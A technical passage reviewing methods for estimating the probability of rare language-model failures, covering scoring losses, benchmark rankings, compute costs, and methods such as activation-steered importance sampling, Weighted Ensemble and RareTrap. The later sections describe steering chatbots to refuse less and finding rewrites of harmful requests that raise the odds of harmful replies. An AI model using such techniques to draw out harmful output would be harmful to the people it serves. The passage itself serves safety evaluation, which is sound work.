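Without the shift, the penalty for a zero is finite only if $\alpha$ is below 1, and overestimates are then penalized more than underestimates. The shift $\varepsilon$ allows a higher $\alpha$ by stopping the weight from becoming infinite at $t = 0$. Using the shift is equivalent to adding $\varepsilon$ to both the true probability and the estimate, then applying the unshifted formula for $B_0$. Adding $\varepsilon$ to the estimate alone would also avoid infinities, but the penalty would then be lowest at $\hat p = p - \varepsilon$ instead of at $p$.

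A shift that is large compared with the probabilities would make the loss insensitive to relative errors. Parulekar and Liu proved that it lowers the penalty by at most a fraction $\eta$, for errors up to a factor of $m_{\max}$, if

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{p_{\min}}{m_{\max}}\left((1-\eta)^{-1/\alpha} - 1\right),$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest true probability. With $\alpha = 1.5$, $p_{\min} = 10^{-9}$, errors up to tenfold and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$, which matches the value they use for their symmetric comparison. For larger errors, the shift can matter much more. If $p = 10^{-9}$ and the estimate is a thousand times too low, the penalty is 26 instead of the unshifted 59.

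At $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0$, the penalty for a zero is

$$\frac{2\left(\sqrt{p+\varepsilon} - \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)^2}{\sqrt{\varepsilon p}} \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{p}{\varepsilon}} - 4 ,$$

where the approximation holds when $p$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$. For $p = 10^{-9}$ and $\varepsilon = 3.5 \times 10^{-12}$, $p/\varepsilon$ is 286, its square root is 16.9, and the penalty is about 30. For $p = 10^{-5}$, $p/\varepsilon$ is 2.9 million, its square root is 1,690, and the penalty is about 3,400. These are almost the same penalties that the unshifted loss would give to an estimate of $\varepsilon$. In effect, choosing $\varepsilon$ means choosing which small number a zero stands for.

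The penalty for the same output is therefore over 100 times as large for a target of $10^{-5}$ as for one of $10^{-9}$. With 65,536 direct samples, the expected penalty is about 1,750 at $p = 10^{-5}$, where 52% of estimates are zero, and about 30 at $p = 10^{-9}$, where nearly all of them are. Direct sampling thus scores much better on the targets where it is least likely to find a hit.

Other reasonable values of $\varepsilon$ give very different penalties. Parulekar and Liu also offer a rule of thumb, $\varepsilon = 0.01\,p_{\min}/m_{\max}$, which gives $10^{-14}$ if errors may be as large as a thousandfold. At $\alpha = 1.5$, a zero costs:

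| True probability | $\varepsilon = 10^{-14}$ | $\varepsilon = 3.5 \times 10^{-12}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | 630 | 30 | 3.4 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 6,300 | 330 | 59 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 63,000 | 3,400 | 630 |

With the largest of these shifts, the penalty for estimating zero when $p = 10^{-9}$ is only slightly larger than the penalty for a tenfold error without any shift. With the smallest shift, the penalty for estimating zero is over 200 times as large.

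Even a few zero estimates can dominate the average loss. Among 256 targets, a single zero estimate for a target with $p = 10^{-5}$ adds about 13 to the average at $\varepsilon = 3.5 \times 10^{-12}$, more than four times what tenfold errors on all the other targets would add. Parulekar and Liu use a shift of $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$ for $\alpha = 2$. With that setting, the same zero has a loss of about 30 million and adds more than 100,000 to the average.

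The scores of methods that often return zero therefore depend heavily on $\varepsilon$. When Parulekar and Liu varied it over four orders of magnitude, the losses of ITGIS and MHIS fell steeply as $\varepsilon$ increased, and at the largest values their ranking relative to the activation methods changed. The comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD changed much less. An average loss in the hundreds for ITGIS or MHIS mostly reflects how many zeros the method returned, how common those targets were, and which $\varepsilon$ the evaluator chose. Leaving the zeros out of the average would be worse, because a method could then improve its score by returning zero for its hardest targets.

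## What the benchmark shows, and what each method costs

Wu and Hilton's benchmark has produced two opposite rankings. Methods that search over text beat the activation methods in 2025 but did much worse than them in 2026. The two research groups differed mainly in how they scored the estimates.

### Searching over text did best after a fitted correction

Wu and Hilton published their results at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. These are the average Itakura–Saito losses over the eight input distributions, after the fitted correction (lower is better):

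| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant (direct sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton think this is because ITGIS relies on a linear approximation, which suits larger models less well, and because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Results also varied a lot between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on icl while ITGIS had 2.30, but ITGIS did better on spanish, with 1.66 against 2.19. QLD hardly beat the constant on hex (2.43 against 2.48) or camel (2.45 against 2.49).

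Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error in the logarithm of the probability, using a new correction fitted to the known answers to minimize that error. Taking the square root of each score and undoing the logarithm gives a typical error. On the four-layer model, the typical error was a factor of 5.3 for MHIS, 7.5 for ITGIS, 9.3 for QLD and 14 for the best constant.

### Activation methods did better on raw estimates

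Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates without any correction. With their SPB loss at the symmetric setting ($\alpha = 1.5$), the averages for the two activation methods were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 |

ITGIS and MHIS, which search over text, had average scores between 225 and 707. Estimating zero for every target would score roughly 600, so at worst these methods did no better than that by this measure.

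GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tie on the two-layer model because of hex, where GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 and QLD had 66. On the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averaged 19 and QLD averaged 52. The overall averages give each distribution equal weight, although hex has only 159 targets on this model and the others have 256 each. Weighting every target equally gives averages of 39.8 for GA-AMLS and 53.0 for QLD.

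All of these losses are high. The true values lie between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, so guessing $10^{-7}$ for every target, without running a model, is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, and its loss on any target is at most 16.2. If the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, its average loss would be 4.6, lower than every average in the table. However, this guess relies on knowing the range of the true values, which the estimators aren't given and a developer facing an unfamiliar failure wouldn't know.

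A high average can also come from a few very bad estimates. If 99 estimates in 100 are wrong by a factor of two and the remaining one is too low by a factor of a million, the average is about 20 (ignoring the shift $\varepsilon$), which is worse than GA-AMLS's score on the one-layer model. A developer therefore can't judge from the averages how far to trust a typical estimate.

### Why the order changed

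Three things changed between the two comparisons: the correction, the loss and a piece of QLD's code.

Removing the correction mattered most, because it greatly increased the loss for estimates of zero. If the correction changes a zero to $10^{-6}$ for a target at $p = 10^{-5}$, the Itakura–Saito loss is 6.7. Without the correction, the SPB loss for the same zero is about 3,400. ITGIS and MHIS return many zeros, while QLD and GA-AMLS return few or none.

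Changing from an asymmetric to a symmetric loss probably mattered much less. Squared error in logarithms is also symmetric, and the search methods still performed best when Wu and Hilton used it with a correction.

The bug was in the routine that finds QLD's direction. The routine looks for the shortest accepting vector by repeatedly moving a point onto the boundary of an inequality it violates, until the point satisfies them all. It then shrinks the vector by 1% and starts again. A small tolerance should let the routine ignore tiny violations, but Parulekar and Liu found that the code applied it in the wrong direction and so treated points just inside a boundary as violations. Wu and Hilton had noticed some minor bugs in how their code handled this tolerance and did not expect them to affect the results. Parulekar and Liu report that their repair improves QLD. The bug can't explain why ITGIS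 and MHIS fell so far behind, since neither uses this routine.

The two rankings are therefore compatible. Estimates from searching over text carried more information about which targets were likelier, but extracting it required known answers. Without correction, the activation methods' estimates were closer to the truth. Applying the fitted correction to GA-AMLS would show whether it also carries more information than MHIS, and would take little work because the estimates already exist.

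Nobody seems to have replicated the GA-AMLS results independently yet. Both groups have released their code.

### QLD wins when underestimates cost more

At $\alpha = 2$ (the Itakura–Saito loss with a small shift), the order of the two activation methods reverses. On the one-layer model, QLD has an average loss of 7.9 and GA-AMLS has 670. QLD does better here because it usually overestimates, and this loss penalizes underestimates heavily.

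A few targets could account for most of the 670. The one-layer average covers 2,048 targets. If one of them had a true probability of $10^{-5}$ and an estimate of $10^{-11}$, it alone would add about 470 to the average at $\alpha = 2$, but only 0.8 at $\alpha = 1.5$. The second reversal shows that GA-AMLS severely underestimates some probabilities, but it gives little indication of how many.

QLD can protect against severe underestimates and still be inaccurate. Wu and Hilton's best constant estimate had a loss of 2.49 on the same model under almost the same formula, about a third of QLD's. Multiplying every GA-AMLS estimate by 1,000 would avoid most of the severe penalties too, but it would also raise many false alarms. For a developer who cares mainly about underestimates, comparing QLD with an inflated GA-AMLS would be a fairer test than comparing it with the raw version.

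Parulekar and Liu gave rarer events more weight by raising the rarity premium $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 at $\alpha = 2$. QLD still led, but by less, because its overestimates are largest for the rarest tokens.

### How the errors change with rarity

Parulekar and Liu also grouped the targets by how often they appeared in the reference runs. Converted to probabilities, the average losses at $\alpha = 1.5$ were:

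| Reference probability | QLD, 1 layer | GA-AMLS, 1 layer | QLD, 2 layers | GA-AMLS, 2 layers | QLD, 4 layers | GA-AMLS, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | 139 | 18 | 108 | 18 | 95 | 19 |
| $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 96 | 19 | 76 | 17 | 72 | 16 |
| $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ | 73 | 16 | 51 | 21 | 45 | 12 |
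| $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 34 | 21 | 36 | 28 | 33 | 20 |
| Above $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 14 | 13 | 15 | 89 | 10 | 31 |

QLD gets steadily worse as targets get rarer. Its estimates fall with the true probability, but far too slowly. On the one-layer model, its loss for the most common group is the same as if every estimate were about 80 times too high. For the rarest group, it is the same as if every estimate were about 5,000 times too high.

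GA-AMLS has similar losses in most groups, and its estimates scatter around the true values instead of lying mostly above them. It does badly only for the most common targets on the two larger models. Severe underestimates increase the loss more for these targets, because the shift in the SPB loss limits the penalty for very rare ones.

Because of this limit, the "symmetric" setting penalizes underestimates of the rarest targets only lightly. An estimator that always returned zero would score about 49 in the rarest group, far better than QLD's 139 on the one-layer model. The light penalty may explain some of GA-AMLS's lead in that group, but it is probably not the main reason, because the comparison with QLD depends little on the size of the shift. GA-AMLS also beat QLD at all three model sizes on squared error in logarithms, which has no shift.

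On hex, GA-AMLS had a loss of 35 on the one-layer model, 273 on the two-layer model and 134 on the four-layer model. Hex accounts for about two thirds of the method's average loss on the two-layer model and 60% on the four-layer one. The likely cause is the shape of the fitted distribution's tails. These failures matter to anyone who wants to use the method, because hex was one of the four distributions available during development and tuning on tokens with probabilities above $10^{-5}$ did not prevent them.

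ITGIS also had trouble with hex. Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures for ITGIS, from 0.2 to 5, and the best on the four-layer model was 5, which is so high that ITGIS is close to direct sampling. Its raw loss at that temperature was 1,520, compared with 309 for MHIS on the same targets at a temperature of 0.67.

### Random error and noisy references

The main GA-AMLS results come from one run per target, but repeated runs on 264 targets agreed closely. Their spread is at most about 0.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, while the standard deviation of the errors across targets ranges from 0.6 to 3.1, depending on the setting. Random variation between runs therefore accounts for at most about 3% of the variance in these errors.

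The noise in the reference probabilities, about 48% at $p = 10^{-9}$, matters somewhat more. In the rarest group of targets, it has a standard deviation of at most 0.19 in base-10 logarithms, so it accounts for about 10% of the variance when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison using only targets with at least 20 reference hits, then only those with at least 50, and the overall pattern remained.

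Choosing targets by their measured probability also creates a selection effect at the lower limit. It includes some tokens whose true probability is below $10^{-9}$ but which happened to appear more often than expected. For example, a token with a true probability of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ has about a 7% chance of appearing at least five times in the $2^{32}$ reference runs, which is enough to qualify. Its reference value is then at least 2.3 times too high, so an accurate estimate would look like an underestimate. This effect slightly favours QLD, but a factor of two or three is small compared with the errors of either method.

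### Time and computation per target

On the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu measured these times for one target:

| Method | Seconds per target | Work for each new target |
|---|---|---|
| QLD | 1.33 | Find a direction, then recombine 65,536 saved activations |
| ITGIS | 72 | 256 batches of 256 inputs, with gradients |
| MHIS | 132 | 3,072 batches of 32 inputs, with gradients |
| GA-AMLS | 408 | 1.8 million proposed moves at each level |

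For 256 targets, QLD takes less than six minutes and GA-AMLS takes 29 hours. Both reuse one set of recorded activations for every target. ITGIS and MHIS have to rerun the whole model for each target, and MHIS discards the first third of its batches while the random walks settle.

GA-AMLS needs about $3 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per target, most of them to compute logits. To score one activation, the algorithm multiplies it by a $512 \times 512$ matrix to undo the whitening and by the $512 \times 48{,}262$ unembedding matrix. This takes $5 \times 10^7$ operations, counting each multiplication and addition separately. A level with 1.8 million proposals then takes $9 \times 10^{13}$, and the 13 to 23 levels that the benchmark targets should need take between $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ and $2.1 \times 10^{15}$. The published counts, from $2.7 \times 10^{15}$ to $3.4 \times 10^{15}$, are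 higher by at most about a factor of three, for reasons that are unclear.

Measured this way, GA-AMLS far exceeds the benchmark's budget. It stays within 65,536 runs of the full model, but on the two-layer model those runs take only about $3 \times 10^{13}$ operations, and the algorithm then performs about 100 times as many. Nobody has reported how ITGIS and MHIS would do with a comparable amount of computation, which would allow them more than 20 times as many samples. More samples would help QLD little, since its accuracy levels off.

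### Direct sampling with the same computation

With the computation that GA-AMLS uses, one can afford far more direct runs than the benchmark's 65,536.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common rule of thumb for the cost of a run: two operations per token for each of the model's weights, not counting the embeddings. A transformer layer of width 512 with the usual proportions has about 3.1 million weights. An input of 33 tokens therefore takes about $2.1 \times 10^8$ operations per layer, plus $5 \times 10^7$ to compute the logits at the last position. With $3 \times 10^{15}$ operations per GA-AMLS estimate, the exchange rate is:

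| Model | Operations per direct run | Direct runs for the cost of one estimate | Direct runs for the cost of 256 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | $2.6 \times 10^8$ | 12 million | 3.0 billion |
| 2 layers | $4.6 \times 10^8$ | 6.5 million | 1.7 billion |
| 4 layers | $8.8 \times 10^8$ | 3.4 million | 0.9 billion |

These figures apply when the software computes logits only at the last position. If it computes them at all 33 positions, one estimate on the two-layer model uses as much compute as about 1.5 million direct runs.

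For a single target, the better method depends on how rare the event is. With 6.5 million direct runs on the two-layer model, a target at $p = 10^{-5}$ gets about 65 hits, for a relative error of 12%. At $10^{-6}$ it gets 6.5 hits and the error is 39%, still well below the typical error of GA-AMLS. At $10^{-7}$ there is a 52% chance of no hits, and at $10^{-9}$ a hit is very unlikely. Direct sampling could therefore have handled the group of common targets on which GA-AMLS did worst with the same compute.

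With many targets, direct sampling does best almost everywhere on the benchmark. Each run of the model gives the top token, so it counts towards every target at once, whereas GA-AMLS must be run separately for each target. On the two-layer model, 256 GA-AMLS estimates take as much compute as 1.7 billion runs of the model. Direct sampling with that many runs gives about 17 expected hits at $p = 10^{-8}$, with an error of about 25%. At $10^{-9}$ it gives 1.7 expected hits and has about a one-in-five chance of returning zero, which adds about 6 to the expected symmetric loss. GA-AMLS had an average symmetric loss of 18 in the rarest group.

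Direct sampling also doesn't rely on a fitted distribution, which could be wrong, and each hit comes with a text that a developer can inspect. On these small models, GA-AMLS is worth the compute only for a few targets rarer than about $10^{-7}$. On the two-layer model, roughly 150 targets are enough to give direct sampling one expected hit at $p = 10^{-9}$, and about 15 are enough at $10^{-8}$.

### Larger models

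The compute comparison favours direct sampling so strongly because the benchmark's models are tiny. On the two-layer model, a full run takes only nine times as much compute as scoring one activation. In a larger model, most of the computation happens in the layers, which GA-AMLS skips when it scores an activation.

*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) gives operation counts for a language model with about seven billion weights in its layers. Each token takes $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ operations in the layers, and computing one set of logits takes $1.05 \times 10^9$. Adding the cost of undoing the whitening, and keeping the number of scored activations at 60 million, the comparison becomes:

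| | Two-layer model, 33 tokens | Larger model, 33 tokens | Larger model, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per direct run | $4.6 \times 10^8$ | $4.6 \times 10^{11}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Operations per scored activation | $5.0 \times 10^7$ | $1.1 \times 10^9$ | $1.1 \times 10^9$ |
| Direct runs for the cost of one estimate | 6.5 million | 140,000 | 4,600 |

With prompts of 1,000 tokens, the compute needed for 256 GA-AMLS estimates would be enough for only about 1.2 million direct runs, far too few to find an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$. The step that uses the most compute would be recording 65,536 calibration activations, which would take as much as 14 estimates. But a developer would have to do this only once for each model and input distribution.

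This calculation assumes that the same settings would work at the larger size, which nobody has tested. The larger model's activations have 4,096 dimensions instead of 512. In theory, the number of Langevin steps needed grows with the cube root of the dimension, so it would double. Whitening would also be less accurate with the same number of calibration inputs. If the activations were normally distributed, sampling error in the covariance matrix would leave the true variance in some whitened directions about 78% above 1, compared with 20% in 512 dimensions. Getting back to 20% would take eight times as many calibration inputs.

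Parulekar and Liu say that all their evidence comes from models with one to four layers, and that the accuracy of GA-AMLS on modern models is untested. Testing it would require reference probabilities from many runs of the model. At 33 tokens per input, $2^{32}$ runs of the larger model would take about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, a thousand times as many as on the two-layer model. Fewer runs could still check probability estimates down to about $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-7}$.

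The saving in compute also depends on the final activation determining the outcome, which it does when the event is a single token. If the failure is a harmful paragraph, the model has to generate the rest of the text before anyone can judge it, and each further token takes another pass through all the layers.

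## Using activations to guide the sampling of real text

GA-AMLS and QLD count an activation as a failure even if no text produces it. Several methods published in 2026 use activations, or similar continuous representations, only to decide which text to try. In importance sampling from a steered model, Weighted Ensemble sampling and RareTrap, every failure found is a real prompt and reply that a developer can read. If the representations guide the sampling poorly, the estimate gets noisier, but these methods don't replace the real distribution with a fitted one. SCARCE, which works through embeddings, only partly has this property.

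The source of randomness also differs from the benchmark's. Steered sampling and Weighted Ensemble fix the prompt and estimate how often a randomly sampled reply is harmful. RareTrap draws random prompts, and SCARCE assumes a random user.

### Importance sampling from a steered model

Angell and colleagues began by drawing 10,000 random replies from each of five chatbots to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without adding a jailbreak. A separate language model scored every reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

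Their estimator samples replies from a copy of the chatbot whose activations are steered as it writes, so that it refuses less often. The unaltered chatbot then computes the probability $P(y)$ that it would have given to each reply $y$. If the steered copy gave the reply probability $Q(y)$, a harmful reply counts with weight $P(y)/Q(y)$, as in any importance sampling. The steered activations may not match any prompt, but this doesn't invalidate the estimate, because the estimator counts harmful replies, not activations, and the unaltered chatbot gives every reply a definite probability.

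Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but they resemble the original model's harmful replies less. Two other settings bring the steered copy closer to the original. The first mixes the two models' probabilities for each token. If the mixture is half and half, and the original gives a token a probability of 0.6 while the steered copy gives it almost none, the mixture gives it about 0.3. The ratio of the original's probability to the mixture's is then about 2, which is the highest this mixture allows for any token. The second setting switches to the original model after a set number of tokens.

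To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues sample replies under many random combinations. They keep the combination $\phi$ that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\, C(y_i)\, \log Q_\phi(y_i),$$

where $C(y_i)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and $w_i$ is the reply's weight. This favours settings that make the original model's own harmful replies likely. They tune on a tenth of the requests and use the result for all of them.

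With 1,000 weighted samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 samples can estimate a probability of about $10^{-4}$. At that probability, 500 direct samples would contain 0.05 hits on average. They also tested two chatbots for flattery and invented facts, with 20 prompts for each trait. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

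The comparison is of little use for probabilities much below $10^{-4}$, because even at $10^{-4}$, 10,000 direct samples contain only about one hit on average. It also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no hits. A request with a true probability of $10^{-5}$ has a 9.5% chance of producing at least one hit in 10,000 samples, and if it does, its reference value is at least ten times too high. Some published estimates are as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, and nobody has checked them.

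An estimate for one prompt is also a poor predictor of the failure probability for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another chatbot rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the model. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability was $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ in the original wording and 0.28 in the worst rewrite. If one wording in 10,000 had the worst rewrite's probability and the others had the original's, the average over wordings would be $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$, more than 200 times the original's probability. Estimating that average requires finding the rare wordings, which again requires a search over prompts.

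### Why long replies make the weights unstable

The weight of a reply is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models accumulate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, treat this as a central difficulty of importance sampling for language models. A simple case shows how fast the problem grows. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 10% in the token's probability. After $T$ tokens, the logarithm of the weight has variance $0.01\,T$, and 1,000 weighted samples are worth about $1000\,e^{-0.01T}$ equally weighted ones:

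| Steered tokens | Variance of the log weight | Value of 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 820 |
| 100 | 1 | 370 |
| 400 | 4 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 10 | less than 1 |

If the original model takes over after 20 tokens, a long reply stays in the first row, because every later ratio is exactly 1. This should work well when the opening words determine whether the model complies. It may not help with an agent that behaves normally for a hundred steps and then deletes a database, because steering the first few tokens would hardly make the deletion more likely.

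Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that do not write out their reasoning first. They sketch an extension to whole conversations, in which the weight is a product over all turns and a simulated user writes the user's messages. The weights would then vary more, and the estimate would also depend on how realistic the simulated user is.

As in the six-digit code example, an ordinary run can miss a kind of harmful reply that steering does not encourage, and no one could tell from the samples that it was missed.

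### Weighted Ensemble: moving effort between partial replies

One can avoid the ratios by sampling every token from the original model and changing only which partial replies get continued. Physicists have used this approach since the 1990s to simulate proteins. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied it to text. (Zixuan Liu, who led that work, is not the Liu who worked on GA-AMLS.) The algorithm has five steps:

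1. Start with $N$ empty replies, each with weight $1/N$.
2. Extend every reply by a few tokens, drawn from the original model.
3. Sort the partial replies into groups with similar internal representations.
4. Give every group about the same number of places. Fill each group's places by drawing from its members in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
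5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

Suppose 1,000 partial replies fall into ten groups, and one unusual group has five members, with a total weight of 0.005. After step 4, this group has 100 members, each with weight 0.00005. A common group with 550 members shrinks to 100, each with weight 0.0055. If four of the replies from the unusual group end up toxic and no others do, the estimate is $4 \times 0.00005 = 0.0002$.

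Like the particles passing through a shield, the copies need no MCMC moves, because each one draws its own next tokens. Multilevel splitting would discard all the partial replies with low scores, but Weighted Ensemble keeps some from every group, so a misleading score can't eliminate a whole group. Step 4 leaves the expected weight of each partial reply unchanged, so the estimate is unbiased for any way of forming the groups and any number of replies.

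The groups determine the variance. Let $\pi_b$ be the probability that a partial reply belongs to group $b$ at some checkpoint, and $\alpha_b$ the share of places that the group gets. For large $N$, the group's contribution to the variance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\pi_b^2}{\alpha_b}\,(U_b + V_b).$$

$V_b$ measures how much the partial replies in group $b$ differ in their chance of ending in failure, and $U_b$ measures how much the next few tokens will change that chance. Good groups contain partial replies with similar chances of failure, which keeps $V_b$ small. Giving a group more places also reduces its contribution, but leaves fewer places for the other groups.

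### A twofold gain, and where it comes from

Liu and colleagues ran their main test on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The event was a continuation that a toxicity classifier scored above a threshold. For one opening, about a million direct samples gave a reference probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. That corresponds to only 13 hits, so the reference has a relative error of about 28%. Each run of Weighted Ensemble used 14,336 samples:

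| How partial stories were grouped | Runs that returned zero | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation in layer 4, then toxicity score | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Last token's activation in layer 3, then toxicity score | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| At random | 91.2% | 0.18 |

Direct sampling of the same size would return zero about 84% of the time. The best version of Weighted Ensemble almost never does, but it reduces the number of samples needed for the same variance by only about half. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 1.6 times the true probability, with many runs too low and a few much too high, so a developer could not rely on a single run. The average over 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference, but its standard error is roughly 25%, so the close match is partly luck.

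Liu and colleagues compared this with the steered sampling of Angell and colleagues and with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to predict how promising a partial reply is and adjusts the next-token probabilities accordingly. They do not report an efficiency for either method, but their published standard deviations imply about 0.6 for steered sampling and 0.5 for the twisted method, both worse than direct sampling. These results don't refute the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues found with chatbots, because the model and the event were very different, and Liu and colleagues may not have tuned a rival method as well as their own.

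The results depend heavily on the signal used to assess unfinished text. A classifier that detects toxic stories isn't very informative on the first few words, even when those words make a toxic ending more likely. The model's activations can contain that information earlier, so the best versions group stories by activations at first and switch to the classifier's score once there is enough text to score. With a bad signal, the algorithm copies stories that are unlikely to become toxic and leaves the more likely ones with few copies and large weights, which is worse than not resampling at all.

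The ideal signal would be the probability that a partial reply will end in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that computing it means summing over every possible continuation, about $10^{47}$ of them for ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary. Before the first token, this probability is $p$ itself, so sampling would be unnecessary if we could compute it.

With Llama-3.1-8B and harmful requests, the events were much more common. For one disinformation request, the reference probability was 2.6%, and Weighted Ensemble with 1,024 samples gave an average of 2.2% over five runs. The estimates' spread was 0.5 percentage points, the same as direct sampling would have. For a request about illegal goods, the reference probability was 0.25% and the spread was less than half that of direct sampling. However, five runs are too few to measure a spread precisely.

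Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when a developer changes the definition of failure after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true probability from $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$, and reused the old samples. Estimates from the Weighted Ensemble versions guided by activations were within about 2% of the true value, while those from the steered and twisted methods were about 60% too low because their proposals had concentrated on stories toxic enough to meet the original threshold. Mixing some of the original model into a proposal keeps the estimate unbiased in theory, but a run of ordinary size can still miss most of the newly included failures.

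### RareTrap: continuous points snapped to tokens

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method for running subset simulation on models whose activations the researchers cannot see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. RareTrap again uses random prompts, and builds them with a small open model, the surrogate, whose token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at its input) are public.

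Each prompt starts as a vector $z$ of 200 independent standard normal numbers. For each of 40 positions, the algorithm computes a point in the surrogate's embedding space,

$$e_\ell(z) = \mu + C^{1/2}\,Q\,R_\ell\,z ,$$

and replaces it with the nearest token. Here $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings. $Q$ places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space, and $R_\ell$ is a rotation that differs from position to position. Both are random but stay fixed throughout the run. The algorithm joins the 40 tokens into a text and sends it to the model under test.

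Subset simulation then moves $z$ and keeps the 10% of prompts with the most extreme replies at each level. The distribution of $z$ is normal by definition, so the method avoids errors from fitting a distribution. The drawback is that the prompts are artificial sequences of loosely related tokens. Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities are useful for comparing models under controlled conditions but do not estimate how often a failure occurs in use.

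They measured two failures without a judge. A reply counts as running on if it reaches 20,000 tokens, and as repetitive if its repetition score is at least 0.99. To compute this score, they took the fractions of the reply's two-, three- and four-token sequences that are distinct, multiplied the three fractions together, and subtracted the product from 1. For example, fractions of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.25 have a product of 0.01, which gives a score of 0.99, exactly at the threshold.

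Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with greedy decoding, so only the prompt was random. Phi-4-reasoning gave overlong replies to all 200 prompts, while Qwen3-14B did so with probability of about 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens with probability $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$, and GPT-5.4 did so with probability 1.3%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's long replies, hidden reasoning used the whole token allowance, so the user would have received no text.

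The choice of surrogate can change these numbers greatly. Nemotron-Nano-9B gave run-on responses to 54.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings and to 0.9% of prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Both figures are valid because the two surrogates define different distributions of prompts.

### How much subset simulation saves, and what snapping costs

Eshra and colleagues do not report an overall gain over direct sampling, but the formula for multilevel splitting gives an upper estimate of the gain. For repetition in Qwen3-14B, a run of 3,700 prompts estimated a probability of $4.1 \times 10^{-4}$. If the samples at every level were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need 86,000 prompts to match it, or 23 times as many. For a probability of 1.6%, which took 1,900 prompts to estimate, the same calculation gives a gain of only 2.3 times. In 16 of the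 40 tests on open-weight models, the failure was so common that 200 direct samples were enough.

The real gains are smaller, because the samples are not independent. Snapping makes this worse because each possible prompt corresponds to a flat-sided region of $z$, so a small move may stay within the region and leave the prompt, and therefore the reply, unchanged. A larger move may change several tokens and lose the long reply.

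Snapping also creates ties. Suppose the algorithm sets a threshold to let 10% of the prompts through, but several have exactly the threshold score and 15% qualify. The published formula still multiplies by 0.1, so that level alone makes the estimate 1.5 times too low. Different prompts can also tie, for example when their replies have the same length. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias the estimates and leave a correction to future work. In all four cases they compared with direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval. They claim accuracy only within the range these comparisons cover.

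### SCARCE: embeddings with a correction

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds the score for subset simulation from labelled examples. It converts each example into an embedding, a vector that summarises it, and looks for a direction or distance that separates failures from harmless cases. The paper calls such a score a ruler.

The first test of SCARCE estimated how often a neural network misclassified slightly altered images of handwritten digits. The average probability of misclassification was 0.4%. SCARCE's average estimation error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of an older version of subset simulation, which gave more than twice the true value. The gain over direct sampling was much smaller. SCARCE used about 670,000 evaluations per image, compared with the million direct samples used to compute the reference value.

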